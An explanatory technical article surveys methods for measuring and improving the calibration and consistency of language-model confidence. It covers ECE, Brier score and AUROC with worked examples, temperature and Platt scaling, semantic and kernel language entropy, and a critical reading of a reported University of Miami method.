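# Methods for making language model uncertainty calibrated and consistent

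## What calibrated and consistent uncertainty means, and how it is scored

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. People use these models to answer questions in fields such as medicine, law and programming, and some of the answers are wrong. An estimate of how likely each answer is to be right helps a reader decide what to check, and lets a program pass doubtful cases to a person. The estimate is calibrated when answers given at 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. It is consistent when rewording doesn't change it and it follows the rules of probability. Some methods build the estimate into how the model produces text, into its weights or into an extra output. Others train the model with an objective that rewards calibration or consistency. All of them need a way to get a confidence estimate from the model and a way to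 score it.

### Three sources of confidence

The pieces of text, called tokens, are short words, parts of longer words, or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Pre-training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next, over a very large body of text. A model with no other training is a base model. The assistants most people use have also gone through post-training, in which developers train the model further on example conversations, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for answers that a program can check.

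The most direct measure of confidence is therefore the token probability, the probability that the model assigns to the next piece of text. It suits multiple-choice questions, where a single token (A, B, C or D) is the whole answer. For a longer answer $s$ to a question $x$, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, multiply the probabilities of the tokens:

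$$C(x,s)=\prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i},\,x)$$

Each token's probability is at most 1, so a long answer tends to get a low product even when it is plainly right. Dividing the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens reduces the effect of length, but it doesn't account for the many ways to word the same answer. Asked for the capital of France, a model may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that confidence in the wording differs from confidence in the meaning.

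Their alternative is sampled confidence, the share of repeated answers that agree in meaning. They ask a model the same question 50 times, reduce each reply to a short standard answer, and count how often each answer appears. If 45 of the 50 replies reduce to "Paris", the sampled confidence in Paris is 0.9.

Stated confidence is a number or phrase the model writes to express how sure it is, such as "90%" or "I'm fairly certain". It is the easiest kind of confidence to obtain and the only kind an ordinary user sees. The model generates it by the same token prediction process as the answer, and nothing in that process ties it to the model's probabilities for the answer.

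Token probability, sampled confidence and stated confidence can differ for the same answer. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, puts probability 0.35 on the reply "Canberra", 0.25 on "It's Canberra", 0.20 on "The capital is Canberra" and 0.20 on "Sydney". The most likely reply has a probability of 0.35, but sampled confidence in Canberra is about 0.80, and the model may well write 99% if the user asks how sure it is. Written reasoning can also make these measures differ. Once a model has worked through a sum and arrived at 42, the token "42" is nearly certain to come next, yet a fresh run might arrive at 36. The token probability at the end of one run reflects only that run's reasoning, while sampled confidence also reflects the variation between runs.

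### Calibration, discrimination and consistency

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the perfect case as

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence}=c)=c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

so that of 100 predictions at 0.8, one expects 80 to be right. The usual picture is a reliability diagram, with confidence along the bottom and the share of right answers up the side; a calibrated model follows the diagonal. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) has an example from questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination. Where OpenAI's GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, close to the diagonal. Its predecessor GPT-3.5 was right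 only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

Calibration is defined by averages over a set of questions, so whether a model is calibrated depends on the set. A model that is overconfident about law and underconfident about biology can be calibrated on an even mixture of the two. Measuring calibration also requires a way to judge which answers are correct. For open-ended replies, researchers use human graders, another language model or overlap with a reference text, and Liu and colleagues warn that this choice profoundly affects the conclusions.

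Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low that confidence is overall. A model that gives 0.52 to every right answer and 0.51 to every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. Good discrimination is enough for choosing which 100 of 1,000 answers a person should check, but deciding whether a 5% risk of error is acceptable also requires accurate confidence levels.

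Consistency is agreement among a model's own answers and probabilities across related questions, rewordings and repeated runs. Checking it needs no answer key, which makes it attractive where nobody yet knows the truth. Researchers look for several kinds:

- Repeated runs of the same question should give similar answers and similar confidences.
- A rewording that leaves the meaning alone should leave the confidence alone too, though in practice it often does not.
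- Probabilities must add up. A model that gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its denial has broken a rule of probability, whatever the truth of the claim; so has one that finds "A and B" likelier than A.
- Stated confidence should match sampled behaviour. A model that writes "95% sure" and gives the same answer in only six runs out of ten is at odds with itself.

According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own output than when it presents the same answer as the user's, even though the evidence for the answer is identical.

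Consistency does not imply calibration, because a model can give a false claim the same high probability however the claim is worded. A model can also be perfectly calibrated on one set of questions and still be inconsistent, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average.

### Missing knowledge and open questions

A model can have low confidence because it lacks the relevant knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the question is ambiguous or has many good answers (aleatoric uncertainty). Liu and colleagues give the example "What is the capital of this country?", which even a perfect model could not answer because the prompt names no country. More training data or a search tool can supply missing knowledge, but when a question is ambiguous, the model should ask the user to clarify it.

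Sampled confidence alone can't distinguish a question with several right answers from one the model doesn't know how to answer. For example, a model asked to name a prime number below 20 has eight right answers to choose from. If it spreads its replies evenly over them, its sampled confidence in each is 0.125, although every reply is right. A model asked for the birth year of an obscure painter may also spread its replies evenly over eight guesses. Its sampled confidence in each is again 0.125, but at most one guess is right, so the chance of error is at least 0.875.

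Liu and colleagues also distinguish a model's uncertainty about a question, which describes the spread over all possible replies, from its confidence in one particular reply. Low uncertainty usually comes with high confidence, but because the model draws its reply at random, it can produce an unlikely answer even when its uncertainty is low.

Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, doubt that the two causes can be cleanly separated in practice. Vague prompts, random sampling and multiple meanings all affect a model's output at once, so they treat the distinction as an approximate aid to analysis. They class the uncertainty on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, as mostly missing knowledge, and the uncertainty on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, as largely ambiguity. The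 second label is surprising because most quiz questions are meant to have one answer. It suggests that the classification depends heavily on how a dataset phrases its questions and records its answers.

### Scoring twenty answers

Most papers use at least one of three measures. In the definitions below, $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

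Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of confidence, weighted by bin size. One sorts the $n$ answers into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$, takes the average confidence and the share of right answers in each, and computes

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the squared gap between confidence and outcome, averaged over the answers:

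$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, ties counting half. With $n_1$ right and $n_0$ wrong answers it is

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf 1[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score. For AUROC, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

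Suppose a model gives 20 answers, 10 with confidence 0.9 and 10 with confidence 0.6, and gets 6 right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the upper bin and zero in the lower one, and each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.15. For the Brier score, the answers at 0.9 contribute 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.3 and those at 0.6 contribute 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.4. Dividing the total of 5.7 by 20 gives 0.285. For AUROC, there are 12 × 8 = 96 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 24 pairs, the wrong one does in another 24, and the remaining 48 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (24 + 24) / 96 = 0.5, which means the confidences don't separate right answers from wrong ones, since the model is right six times out of ten whether it reports 0.9 or 0.6.

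Suppose a model gives the same 20 answers, each with a confidence of 0.6. Twelve are right, so ECE is 0. The Brier score falls to 0.24 and AUROC stays at 0.5. This model is calibrated, and it is consistent across runs and rewordings, but its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It would also fail the test that probabilities add up to 1, since it would give 0.6 to both a claim and its denial. A useful model with the same 12 right answers might give 0.9 to ten answers, of which 9 are right, and 0.3 to the other ten, of which 3 are right.

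| Confidences of the model | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.9 (6 right), ten at 0.6 (6 right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| Twenty at 0.6 (12 right) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Ten at 0.9 (9 right), ten at 0.3 (3 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

ECE does not distinguish the last two rows, so it should not be reported alone. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports an example from real training. A model trained only on a calibration loss reached an ECE of nearly zero, but its accuracy went to 25% as it drifted towards random guessing.

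The number of bins also affects ECE. Suppose 9 of the ten answers at 0.6 were right in the example, and still 6 of the ten at 0.9. With ten equal bins, the two groups land in separate bins, each with a gap of 0.3, so ECE is 0.3. With two bins split at 0.5, all 20 answers land in the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so ECE is 0. Wide bins let overconfidence and underconfidence cancel, while very narrow bins can make ECE too high. If a calibrated model's 20 confidences differ slightly around 0.6 and each answer has its own bin, every bin has an accuracy of 0 or 1, and ECE is about 0.48 even though the model is calibrated. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins and cautioned that the binning may have affected one of their results. Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed version of ECE instead of fixed bins. Two ECE values are comparable only when the binning and the number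 of answers are similar.

The Brier score needs no bins and has a property that ECE lacks. It is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the reported probability is the true one. The proof takes two lines. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model reports $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

and since the last term does not contain $q$, the expression is smallest when $q=p$ and only then.

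Many scores that look reasonable fail this test. For example, if we use the plain gap instead of the squared gap, a model whose answer is right with probability 0.7 gets an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 for reporting 1. A model trained on that score would learn to exaggerate its confidence. The other common proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Pre-training minimises this same score, under the name of cross-entropy, which matters for calibration.

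The same algebra splits the Brier score into two parts. For the first model in the table, the score of 0.285 consists of 0.045 for miscalibration (half the answers, with a squared gap of 0.09) and 0.24 for outcomes that its confidences fail to predict. Removing the miscalibration gives the second row, and only better discrimination can lower the score from there to 0.15. Because the Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, it is a sensible training target. It is harder to use for diagnosis, because a model with higher accuracy can have a better Brier score despite worse calibration. Researchers therefore usually report ECE and AUROC alongside it.

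### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It grouped the answer options A to D into bins by the token probability the model gave them, then compared the probabilities in each bin with the share of options that were correct. Before post-training, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 and the bars lay almost on the diagonal. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074.

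Both figures would probably be larger if the plots counted only the chosen answer. They count all four options of each question, and a strong model gives many of the wrong options a probability near zero, where there is little room for a gap. The plots also cover only token probabilities, and they do not show which stage of post-training was responsible because OpenAI did not separate the stages.

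Nakkiran and colleagues have since tested the pattern more widely, with sampled confidence, in over 650 evaluations of models from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were not, and they were mostly overconfident. In one family of models based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained further on example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the answers people preferred.

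Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on proper scoring rules, of which cross-entropy loss is one. Suppose a base model's sampled confidence is 0.7 on questions where it is right 60% of the time. Slightly lowering the probability of its top answer whenever its confidence is 0.7 would reduce the loss, and long pre-training should already have made such a simple improvement. They prove that calibration is equivalent to the absence of such improvements, but they assume that pre-training finds them, with partial theory and experiments as support. Preference training and rewards for correctness are not based on a proper scoring rule, so the argument gives no reason to expect calibration from them. If a reward gives no credit for "I don't know", guessing has a higher expected reward than admitting uncertainty.

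The network can make this adjustment only if it can predict how its own answers will be distributed before it writes the first token. That is plausible for a trivia question, but the answer to a mathematics problem with written reasoning depends on steps the model has not taken yet. Base models did lose their calibration on such problems, becoming underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it won only a weak plurality of the runs, so its share understated how reliable it was.

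Model size seems to matter less for calibration than people once hoped. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* suggested, based on the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that calibration may improve with scale, but Nakkiran and colleagues found no link between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered directly. Pre-training doesn't guarantee good calibration either. In *Phases of Uncertainty*, Durai (2025) trained several copies of the small GPT-2 model and found that, late in training, confidence kept rising while calibration got worse, especially on text unlike the training data.

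*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026) argues that ordinary training will keep degrading calibration for as long as developers measure only accuracy. The damage appears to be reversible, though. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning reached an average ECE of 0.034 and AUROC of 0.879 after supervised training on correct answers. The training data covered the same seven benchmarks used for testing, so this is evidence of repair only on familiar tasks.

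### Temperature scaling, the older repair

Before anyone retrained language models for calibration, the standard remedy was to correct the numbers afterwards. Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular for this in 2017, working mainly with image classifiers. The network's weights stay fixed. One divides every logit $z_k$ by a single positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

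$$q_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. At $T=2$, a yes-or-no confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and one of 0.6 becomes about 0.55. Users of language models set the same parameter by hand to make text more or less random. To calibrate a model, one instead chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a few hundred or a few thousand questions with known answers.

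*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces temperature scaling to a test of calibration that the statistician David Cox published in 1958. It also shows that the loss is convex in $1/T$, so any competent optimiser finds the best value. If the model gets every calibration question right, however, the best temperature is zero, which makes the model completely certain of every answer. This can happen by luck when the set of questions is small, and temperature scaling then increases overconfidence. Restricting $T$ to values of at least 1 prevents this.

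Temperature scaling worked well for its original purpose. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. A correction that fits a full matrix of weights to the logits raised the ECE to 25.5%, because it had thousands of parameters and too few examples to fit them. Temperature scaling also keeps the options in the same order, so the model's answers and accuracy do not change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other correction linear in the logits has this property.

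What keeps it safe also limits it. On yes-or-no questions, or whenever the only input is a single confidence that the answer is right, the corrected number is an increasing function of the old one. If answer A had higher confidence than answer B before, it still does afterwards. Every comparison inside the AUROC formula comes out as it did, and discrimination stays exactly where it was. In the example of the twenty answers, no $T$ can make the confidences informative. (With three or more options the order across questions can shift, since the result depends on how the remaining probability is spread. At $T=0.5$ a question with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 ends up with a top confidence of 0.51, while one with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 moves past it to 0.63. This is a side effect of the formula, and the fit does not aim at it.)

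A single temperature also has trouble correcting the level, because it can move a yes-or-no confidence towards 0.5 or away from it but never across it. If a model reports 0.8 on answers that are right 15% of the time, even an enormous $T$ can't bring the confidence below 0.5. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports what looks like such a case. When GPT-5-mini rated sentences on one emotional scale, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.624. Temperature scaling reduced this only to 0.351, with a Brier score of 0.251, almost exactly what a constant confidence of 0.5 would score. Platt scaling, an older method that fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and turns a logit $z$ into $az+b$, reached an ECE of 0.005. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that in the yes-or-no case temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $b=0$,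 and here the correction needed a nonzero $b$. The Brier score after Platt scaling was still 0.130. If accuracy was near 15%, as the other figures imply, a constant confidence of 0.15 would have scored about 0.128, so Platt scaling corrected the level but the resulting confidence still barely distinguished right ratings from wrong ones.

A temperature fitted on one task may also not suit another. Guo and colleagues assume that the questions used to fit $T$ and those the model answers later come from the same distribution, but a language model in general use keeps getting new kinds of question. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models that reasoned in writing were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on competition problems. School mathematics would need a $T$ below 1 and competition problems a $T$ above 1, so a value fitted on either would worsen calibration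 on the other, and a compromise would suit neither. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) found a milder form of this problem in BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error on data like the training data. On unfamiliar data, label smoothing reduced it instead, by setting the training target for the right answer somewhat below 1.

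In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a language model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) from 0.195 to 0.113, and further training with calibration as part of the objective reduced it to 0.024.

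## Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning

Temperature scaling adjusts a confidence the model has already produced, so it does little for discrimination. Asking the model the same question several times provides new information about how settled its answer is. The best-known method for using this information is semantic entropy, which measures how widely the replies spread over different meanings. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a journal version in *Nature* in 2024.

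### From ten replies to one number

*Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A program sends the question to the model, say, ten times and collects the replies. It then puts two replies in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A second language model, often a small one called DeBERTa, judges entailment. "She was born in 1923" entails "She was born in the 1920s", but the second doesn't entail the first, so these replies go into separate groups.

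Next, the program adds up the probabilities of all the wordings $s$ in each group $C$ and takes the entropy of the totals, after rescaling them to add up to 1:

$$p(C\mid x)=\sum_{s\in C}p(s\mid x),\qquad \text{SE}(x)=-\sum_{C}p(C\mid x)\,\ln p(C\mid x)$$

Many commercial providers don't reveal token probabilities. Without them, the share of replies in each group can serve as an estimate of $p(C\mid x)$. *HalluScan* (2026), which compares methods for detecting false answers, uses this estimate.

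Suppose the ten replies fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.25+0.32+0.23=0.80 \text{ nats}$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 if all ten replies agree and $\ln 10$, or about 2.30 nats, if all ten differ in meaning.

Grouping answers by meaning keeps different wordings of the same answer from counting as uncertainty. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, the model spread its probability over three wordings of "Canberra" and one of "Sydney". The entropy is 1.36 nats over the four wordings but only 0.50 over the two meanings. Nikitin and colleagues give a starker example, in which one model answers a question about the capital of France with various random cities, while another gives paraphrases of "It is Paris". If the token probabilities match, the entropy over wordings can be the same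 for both models, although the second has no uncertainty about the answer.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the sampled answers are spread across meanings, so it can't be read as a probability of error. Ten answers split into groups of 7 and 3 have an entropy of 0.61, while ten split into groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 0.94, yet the leading answer has a sampled confidence of 70% in both cases. Converting entropy into a probability requires a set of questions with known answers. Most studies therefore test only how well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones, using AUROC.

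The grouping step can also introduce errors. If answer A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A should mean the same as C, but an entailment model's judgements don't always follow this rule. A common version of the procedure compares each new answer with one representative of each existing group, and the groups can then depend on the order of the answers.

### Kernel language entropy

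Semantic entropy treats any two groups as completely different. Nikitin and colleagues point out that it separates "apple" from "granny smith" as strongly as "apple" from "house". Their alternative, kernel language entropy, replaces the groups with degrees of similarity.

The program builds a graph with one node for each reply and a link between each pair, and the entailment model's judgements set the weight $W_{ij}$ of each link. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of each node's total weight, then $L=D-W$ is the graph's Laplacian, and the heat kernel

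$$K=e^{-tL}$$

gives a similarity for every pair, including pairs that are connected only through other replies. The number $t$ controls how far similarity spreads through the graph. After rescaling $K$ so that its diagonal adds up to 1, one computes its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and takes their entropy, $-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i$. Physicists call this the von Neumann entropy and use it for mixtures of quantum states.

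With two replies of similarity $s$, the rescaled matrix and its eigenvalues are

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&s\\s&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda=\frac{1+s}{2},\ \frac{1-s}{2}$$

The entropy is 0.69 if the replies have nothing in common, 0.33 if their similarity is 0.8, and 0 if their meanings are identical. Count-based semantic entropy can only be 0.69 or 0 here, depending on whether the entailment model judges the replies to have the same meaning. Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their measure. They also report better results than earlier methods across 60 combinations of models and tasks, with models of up to 70 billion parameters.

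Similar answers can still contradict each other. If a question asks for a year and the replies split evenly between 1923 and 1924, at least half of them are wrong. A similarity measure that treats the two years as close will understate the uncertainty. Degrees of similarity help most when an approximately correct answer is acceptable.

### Cost, missing answers and temperature

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) compares the two measures with others that need less compute, using twelve models that answer questions about images and have 2 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows the average AUROC by answer length, and the compute needed relative to generating one answer.

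| Measure | Cost | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1× | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Highest token entropy, at temperature 1 | 2× | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Probability of "True" when the model checks its own answer | 2× | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, 5 samples | 6× | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 11× | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
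| Kernel language entropy, 10 samples | 11× | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Kernel language entropy beat semantic entropy at every length, by 0.02 to 0.04. Yarin Gal co-authored this study, *Kernel Language Entropy* and the *Nature* paper, so the comparison isn't fully independent. The extra samples helped little on short answers, where token entropy came within 0.01 of the best result with less than a fifth of the computation. Ten replies to a multiple-choice question formed only 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average, so there was little variation to measure. On long answers from the largest models, asking the model to check its own answer scored 0.76, compared with 0.72 for kernel language entropy.

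None of the measures was good enough to rely on alone. With an error rate of 20% allowed among the answers given, kernel language entropy let the models answer 46% of the questions on average. The models were right on 61% of all questions, so a measure that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would have let them answer about 76%.

Sampling takes most of the compute. Comparing ten replies in pairs also takes up to 90 entailment checks (45 pairs in two directions), while the matrix arithmetic is negligible. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes adding samples only until the estimate is good enough, so easy questions need fewer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by predicting semantic entropy from the network's internal state in a single pass.

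Estimates from few samples are less reliable. If the true share of an answer is 0.7, its share in ten runs is typically off by about 0.14, and in 50 runs by about 0.06. Small samples also bias the entropy downwards, because they leave out rare meanings. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, ten runs will miss the second answer with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, and the estimated entropy will then be 0 instead of the true 0.20. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) finds that corrections for missing meanings help most when there are very few samples.

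One such correction comes from the Good-Turing method, which also serves to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Answers that appear only once suggest that others remain unseen. With $N$ replies, $K$ groups and $n_1$ groups of a single reply, *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives the estimated number of meanings as

$$\hat K=\frac{KN}{N-n_1}$$

For groups of 7, 2 and 1, the estimate is 30/9, or about 3.3 meanings instead of 3. If all ten replies differ in meaning, the formula divides by zero, so another method is needed. If all ten agree, the estimate is one meaning, which leaves out the missing 5% answer in the last example.

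The sampling temperature changes the spread of the answers. If a model's answers are single tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, the entropy is 0.80 nats. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 and the entropy falls to 0.35, while at a temperature of 2 it rises to 1.02. At temperatures close to zero, the model gives its top answer almost every time and looks certain about everything. Entropies are therefore comparable only at the same temperature, and a cut-off chosen at one temperature won't suit another.

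Developers often prefer a low temperature for the answer that the user sees. Seifi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 for that answer and ran the model again at 1 to estimate uncertainty. When they measured uncertainty by the highest token entropy on short answers, the second run raised AUROC from 0.62 to 0.75. They did not make this comparison for semantic entropy, where they always sampled at a temperature of 1.

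### Why agreement can be calibrated in base models

When sampled confidence is calibrated, Nakkiran and colleagues speak of semantic calibration. Their definition uses a function $B$ that assigns every reply $z$ to a question $x$ to a class of equivalent answers. The probability of class $k$ is

$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k}p(z\mid x)$$

The semantic confidence $c$ is the probability of the most likely class, $k^*$. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with confidence $c$, the correct answer belongs to $k^*$ in a fraction $c$ of cases. The definition therefore covers only the most common answer, which may differ from the one a user receives. In the example with groups of 7, 2 and 1, the confidence of 0.7 applies only to the answer in the group of 7.

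Their tests took factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and mathematics problems from GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level). The models included the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. Each prompt contained five example answers and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence, or written reasoning before the answer (chain of thought). For most of the mathematics problems, a text-matching rule extracted the final answer. For the other questions, another language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, reduced the replies to short answers and grouped them. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated on all four sets, and whether they used a phrase or a sentence made little difference.

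A formula makes precise their argument that miscalibration leaves an easy saving in the pre-training loss. Suppose the most common answer has confidence $c$ and is right with probability $a$. Now multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by $e^{\tau}$ and rescale the total to 1. The expected cross-entropy changes by

$$\Delta(\tau)=\ln\bigl(1-c+c\,e^{\tau}\bigr)-a\tau$$

At $\tau=0$ the slope of this expression is $c-a$, so if confidence and accuracy differ, a small change in $\tau$ in one direction lowers the loss. With $c=0.7$ and $a=0.6$, the best value of $\tau$ is about −0.44, which lowers the loss by 0.023 nats per question. A model is therefore calibrated at every level of confidence exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

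The assumption that pre-training finds these adjustments has to hold on each of the four question sets separately, because better results on one set could hide worse results on another. The model generates text token by token, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to adjust the probability of the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network can make this adjustment if the network can already compute, at each point in the reply, how likely the reply is to give the model's most common answer.

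They tested this condition by training a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. The test needs no answer key because the adapter is trained to match the model's answers, right or wrong. Across five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the three answer styles, models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated. The correlation supports the theory, but it comes from one model family and one problem set, GSM8K.

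Base models that were calibrated when they answered mathematics problems immediately lost that calibration when they reasoned first. Chain of thought can therefore improve a model's answers while making the agreement between them a worse estimate of accuracy.

The effect of post-training depends on the objective. Supervised instruction tuning uses cross-entropy on example answers, so the argument still applies, which fits the earlier result for Mistral 7B. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of many instruction-tuned models to reinforcement learning, but their evidence for this is less direct. The Mistral comparison isolates preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers, and the other instruction-tuned models went through several training stages whose effects the tests can't separate. After reinforcement learning or preference optimisation, agreement between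 sampled answers may still help to rank them, but it needs checking against known answers before anyone treats it as a probability.

### The University of Miami method

In October 2026 several news outlets reported a University of Miami method for detecting unreliable answers. Finance.ua's *Ученые разработали метод, который может научить ИИ говорить «я не знаю»* presents work from two separate papers as a single method. One paper is about checking how stable a model's probabilities are, and the other is about estimating which answers the model hasn't shown. The 116 experiments that the article cites for the whole method concern only the stability check.

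In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) start from the probabilities of repeated replies, as semantic entropy does, but argue that these probabilities are themselves uncertain. To estimate how uncertain they are, the researchers turn the list of probabilities into a smooth curve, treat the curve as a state of a simulated quantum system, and calculate how much the system's states shift when they slightly disturb the curve. This is ordinary computation with equations borrowed from physics, and it doesn't change the language model.

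Each reply's probability $p$ then becomes the value $\hat p$ that maximises

$$-\ln\bigl(\hat p^2+(1-\hat p)^2\bigr)-\frac{\lambda}{U(p)}\,\text{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)$$

Here $U(p)$ is the estimated uncertainty, $\lambda$ is a constant, and KL measures how far $\hat p$ has moved from $p$. The first term is largest at $\hat p=0.5$, so unstable probabilities move towards one half, while stable ones stay close to their original values. The final score is the Rényi entropy of the groups, $-\ln\sum_C p(C)^2$, which gives less weight to rare answers than ordinary entropy does.

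The 116 experiments combined eight models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, four question sets, two lengths of answer and three levels of numerical precision. Vipulanandan and colleagues report that their score won more often than semantic entropy and other measures, both on AUROC and on accuracy after discarding the least certain answers. They summarise the comparison as win rates, which don't show how large the gains were. For individual settings, they describe the AUROC as comparable to or higher than that of existing methods. They acknowledge that the models were small and that the method needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with many commercial systems.

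Their worked example raises doubts about why the score performs well. They asked a model ten times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It answered "Saudi Arabia" five times and named five other countries once each. Vipulanandan and colleagues write that the adjustment raises the probability of Saudi Arabia, but in their table it falls from 0.888 to 0.859. They also credit the adjustment with lowering the entropy from 0.225 to 0.130 (in base-10 logarithms), but the first figure is ordinary entropy and the second is Rényi entropy. The Rényi entropy before the adjustment, calculated from the same table, is 0.101, so the adjustment raised it.

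The estimate of unseen answers has even less support from language models. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, ran 360 experiments on artificial distributions and on word counts from Shakespeare and Google's text collection. Their method starts from the Good-Turing estimate $\hat M=n_1/N$ of the total probability of unseen answers and moves it slightly towards one half:

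$$\text{logit}(\hat M^{\dagger})=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,\text{logit}(\hat M),\qquad \text{logit}(m)=\ln\frac{m}{1-m}$$

With the chosen constants, the factor $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ always lies between 0.97 and 0.99, so the corrected estimate is very close to the Good-Turing estimate. The two performed about equally well in the artificial tests.

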